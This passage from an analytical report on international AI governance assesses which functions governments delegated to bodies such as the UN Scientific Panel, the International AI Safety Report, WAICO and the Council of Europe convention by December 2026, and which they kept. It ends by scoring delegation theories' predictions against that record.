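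Chernobyl led states to delegate more to the IAEA, but its new task was mainly to pass on warnings and arrange help. A similar AI accident would most likely speed up the adoption of incident reporting and common safety standards. It would strengthen the case for inspections only if governments thought inspectors could have prevented it. If governments blamed a rival for the accident, they might become even less willing to share information.

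Cheap verification that protected secrets would change the predictions more, because it would reduce the largest drawback in the table. If the United States and China could each prove that a data center had followed a rule without revealing what else it had done, inspection would begin to resemble the narrow checks that the superpowers accepted at missile factories. The two governments might still prefer to run the system themselves, but they would have more reason to involve an organization if other countries also demanded proof, or if neither trusted the other to operate the neutral data center.

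The spread of AI could strengthen or weaken the case for delegation. As more countries became able to build dangerous systems, a central body would become more useful because it would replace more separate agreements. But if those systems also needed fewer chips, inspectors would find it harder to locate them. Greater equality between the two leading countries could also increase the monitoring needed. In Gan's model, giving the country behind as much computing power as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

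Some events would count against these predictions. If the United States and China let international staff inspect their military data centers while the inspection technology was still easy to defeat, that would mean the fear of losing secrets matters less than the theories imply. If governments could not agree even on a shared system for reporting civilian accidents, that would mean either that a central body saves them less than the theories imply, or that rivalry spreads further into harmless work.

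## What governments have delegated and kept on AI so far

By December 2026, governments had set up, or agreed to set up, several international bodies for AI. None of the global ones can inspect a data center, take a model off the market or punish a company. Most summarize research, compare tests or write voluntary standards.

| Body | Task | Who chooses its members | Staff and money | Main limits |
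|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarizes existing research once a year | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts whom the Secretary-General recommends | Existing UN staff, voluntary contributions | No policy prescriptions, no military AI |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together for up to two days a year | The Assembly's president picks two co-chairs | Same as the Panel | No binding decisions, no military AI |
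| International AI Safety Report | Summarizes research on general-purpose AI | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | Britain provides the secretariat | No policy recommendations |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Compares ways of testing models | Each government sends its own institute | No central staff or budget | No power to demand access to a model |
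| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Writes technical standards, including some for AI | Governments elect its leaders, and governments and companies send experts | Permanent staff, members' dues | Standards are voluntary |
| Joint AI committee of two standards organizations, ISO and IEC | Writes technical and management standards for AI | National standards bodies send experts | The American standards body runs the secretariat | Standards are voluntary |
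| Council of Europe convention on AI | Reviews how its parties protect rights | Each party sends representatives | Existing Council of Europe staff | No national defence, no fines |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Promotes training, shared technology and common standards | Member states sit on its council | Its own secretariat, dues, donations and paid projects | No military AI |

### A scientific panel that the United States opposed

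The UN Panel is close to what the theories predict governments would create first, a shared source of information that requires them to reveal few secrets. The UN General Assembly set up both the Panel and the Dialogue in an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation.

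The Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. When his list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian expert whom it linked to a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported.

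The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the Panel cannot regulate anything, so the direct loss of sovereignty is small. The United States may have worried about the process that Barnett and Finnemore describe, in which officials who define a problem shape what governments later ask for. It also gains less from pooled research than most countries do, because American companies and agencies have unpublished knowledge about frontier models.

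Supporters wanted different things from the Panel. The European Union stressed its scientific independence, while China wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

Governments made sure that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would not have a powerful secretariat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that UN agencies were competing for mandates and shrinking donations, so governments limited the UN's role to administration and logistics. They would not give even this role to the UN's digital office. The Secretary-General must find staff within existing resources, and outside donors can add money if they do so publicly. The Panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026, after Spain offered to host it. In the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide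 whether the Panel continues.

Principal-agent theory predicts this kind of control. But the resolution does not let governments approve the Panel's reports line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. The co-chairs only have to hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* warns that it is still unclear whether governments will filter the reports in some other way or whether the Panel sets its own agenda.

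The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, the Panel found that policymakers need scientific evidence but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. One co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it can evidently still put some pressure on governments.

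Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A Dialogue normally produces only a summary by its co-chairs, but in 2027 the co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. Guterres, who heads the UN secretariat, used the Geneva meeting to announce several initiatives, including a global fund for AI and a network to help countries build AI skills (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). He was proposing new work for the UN while governments had given the Panel no new money.

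### Why there are two scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report predates the UN Panel and covers a narrower subject. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it after hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists an interim version in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025. A second full report followed in February 2026. An international panel advises Bengio, but the British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Participating governments have therefore relied on one government's staff instead of creating an organization, much as the members of an informal forum do.

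China and the European Union backed the second report. The United States had supported the first but declined to back the second.

The difference in membership probably explains why governments pay for two summaries of much the same evidence under the same scientist. They would have little reason to do so if they centralized research only to save money. Every UN member has a vote on who sits on the Panel, whereas Britain and a smaller group of governments shaped the earlier report. Britain could also start sooner because it did not need the General Assembly's agreement. The duplication has some value because readers can compare the two reports, but Bengio's role in both makes them less independent.

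### Shared tests and voluntary standards

Governments began cooperating on AI testing without a treaty. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. China was not a member. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

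In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Common methods are therefore useful even to governments that trust one another. Governments could easily cooperate on this test because Meta had already published the model's weights, so nobody had to reveal a secret. Access to unreleased models still depends on agreements between companies and individual governments.

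ISO and IEC needed even less from governments. Their members are national standards bodies, some of them private, and their joint committee on AI has worked since 2017. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In 2023 the committee completed ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage the risks of its AI systems. Private auditors can certify that a company follows it, but they check the company's procedures, not whether a particular model is safe.

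Governments have more influence in the ITU, which is a UN agency. In July, the ITU launched a focus group on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). The group will look for ways to keep agents identifiable and under human control. ITU focus groups gather experts before any formal standard exists.

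### A treaty with little central oversight, and the European exception

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but they have more choice over how to deal with private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

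Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention oversees its own compliance and reports to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations. Monitoring by report is one of the less demanding kinds of delegation. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which gives no date for its entry into force. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

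EU governments have delegated far more to their own institutions. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. The Act exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

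This is an exception to the prediction that states will keep enforcement. The theories can partly explain it, since EU members already shared a market and had delegated similar powers over competition and subsidies. Also, most companies that build frontier models are foreign, so EU governments give up less by letting the Commission supervise them than the United States would.

### China's new organization

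WAICO is the most ambitious new organization in formal terms. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, its future headquarters, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founders included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, and ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States was not among them. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

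The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) describes an organization with two organs, a council of member states and a secretariat. Its job is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help build skills, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source software. It can work only on civilian AI. Members pay dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. Companies and individuals can also contribute, if the council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. This money could make the secretariat less dependent on governments, but it could also give Chinese technology companies influence.

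The council first tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 signatories joined, at least 25 would have to attend, and 17 of those 25 could outvote the rest. This pools authority, since no member has a veto, but members give up little by pooling it over these tasks.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and it had not taken effect by late August. Magliveras points out that WAICO could start with three members and stay small. Two members could then meet without the third, though both would have to agree.

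Poorer countries would want such a body because few can afford to train engineers or build large data centers alone. That need does not explain why China started a new organization in Shanghai when the ITU and other UN agencies already offer some of the same help. President Xi Jinping called the organization an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). As the host, China can expect influence over staff and priorities, and other governments may accept help more readily from an organization than directly from Beijing. Magliveras also cites a suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023.

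WAICO does not fit Gruber's account of go-it-alone power, because countries outside it do not appear to lose anything they had before. China therefore has to attract members with benefits.

### What governments have kept

The United States decides for itself who may buy its most advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using chips abroad that they could not import (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The US government grants or refuses these licences, even for data centers in other countries.

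The American government has relied on voluntary commitments from its own companies. In September 2026 executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

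The accord reflects part of the argument for neutral bodies, but an auditor hired by the company may worry about losing the contract after a critical report. Foreign governments also have no say in choosing the auditors, so they may not trust the results.

Britain wants other countries to agree on principles first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so governments would need someone else to do any checking.

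Governments have also kept military AI out of almost everything they have delegated. The UN resolution and the WAICO agreement cover only civilian uses, and the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence. Government experts are still discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons in separate talks.

### Calls for independent oversight

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to go much further. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk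 management framework within a year* (2026).

The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common ways to verify risks and should hold AI companies accountable, as they do aircraft and drug makers, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. In September one candidate to succeed him had called for rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

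The closing document of the summit in Barbados mainly called for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share, and they also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

The leading powers had already taken positions that make independent oversight difficult. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI, and five months later the United States voted against the Panel. China supports a role for the UN and voted for the Panel, but WAICO has no inspectors and China has mostly emphasized development. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, wants comprehensive international frameworks that give its members a fair say. Britain announced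 its plan a week after Guterres spoke in Barbados. It comes closest to his on incidents and independent checks, but it starts with principles rather than a new body.

### How the predictions did

| Function | Prediction | Record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on risks | Delegated early, under supervision | The UN Panel and the British-led report | Held |
| Supporting implementation | Delegated early | WAICO signed, UN fund announced | Partly held |
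| Sharing incident reports | Delegated early for civilian accidents | Proposals, but no global duty to share | Failed so far |
| Setting standards | Staff draft, governments decide | National and company experts draft voluntary standards | Partly held |
| Safety research | Shared methods, no central laboratory | Joint tests by national institutes | Held |
| Distributing access | Delegated for training and older models | WAICO's plans and proposed pools of chips | Untested |
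| Certifying regulators | Possible for civilian AI | No global scheme | Untested |
| Inspecting data centers | Narrow, and only after better technology | No international inspectorate | Untested |
| Controlling inputs | Kept by governments | American export licences | Held |
| Developing frontier AI | Kept by the leaders | Companies in the leading countries | Held |

The theories' predictions fail most clearly on sharing information about AI incidents. The OECD collects news reports of incidents, but no global agreement requires governments to share what they know. The theories may have underestimated how much governments and companies want to hide embarrassing failures, or negotiations may simply take longer than four years.

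Experts from companies and national bodies write AI standards, while an international secretariat mostly organizes the meetings, so the prediction about standards was wrong about who drafts them. Governments have not had to settle the harder question of which test results should keep a model off the market.

Need explains fairly well which AI issues governments cooperate on, but not which countries take part. A network that compares tests of advanced AI would be more useful if it included China, which has some of the leading developers. Two scientific reports and a separate Chinese organization also duplicate work that one body could do more cheaply. Rivalry between the major powers and competition for other countries' support explain these choices better than need does.

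American policy is the best evidence that domestic politics affects delegation. Under President Biden, the United States hosted the testing network's first meeting and signed the Council of Europe convention. Under President Trump, it voted against the Panel and declined to back the second safety report. AI was more capable in 2026 than in 2024, so the need for shared information had probably grown, but the new administration was less willing to delegate.

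Governments have so far preferred informal arrangements. The testing network, the British-led report and the proposed Manchester Compact all avoid creating a new formal organization. Vabulas and Snidal explain this kind of preference by efficiency, and Roger explains it by domestic politics. Both explanations fit, and the record is too short to choose between them.

The record on AI so far is also a weak test of the theories as a whole. It covers only a few bodies, and they are not independent cases, since Britain and Bengio each have a leading role in two of them. Anyone who applies the theories to AI in 2026 also already knows much of the outcome, so a good fit is weaker evidence.

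The functions that governments have kept are particularly weak evidence of what they will delegate later, because international inspections rarely begin when a field is new. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries took effect in 1970. In 1949, a researcher could have wrongly concluded from the failure of the Baruch Plan that states would never accept such inspections.
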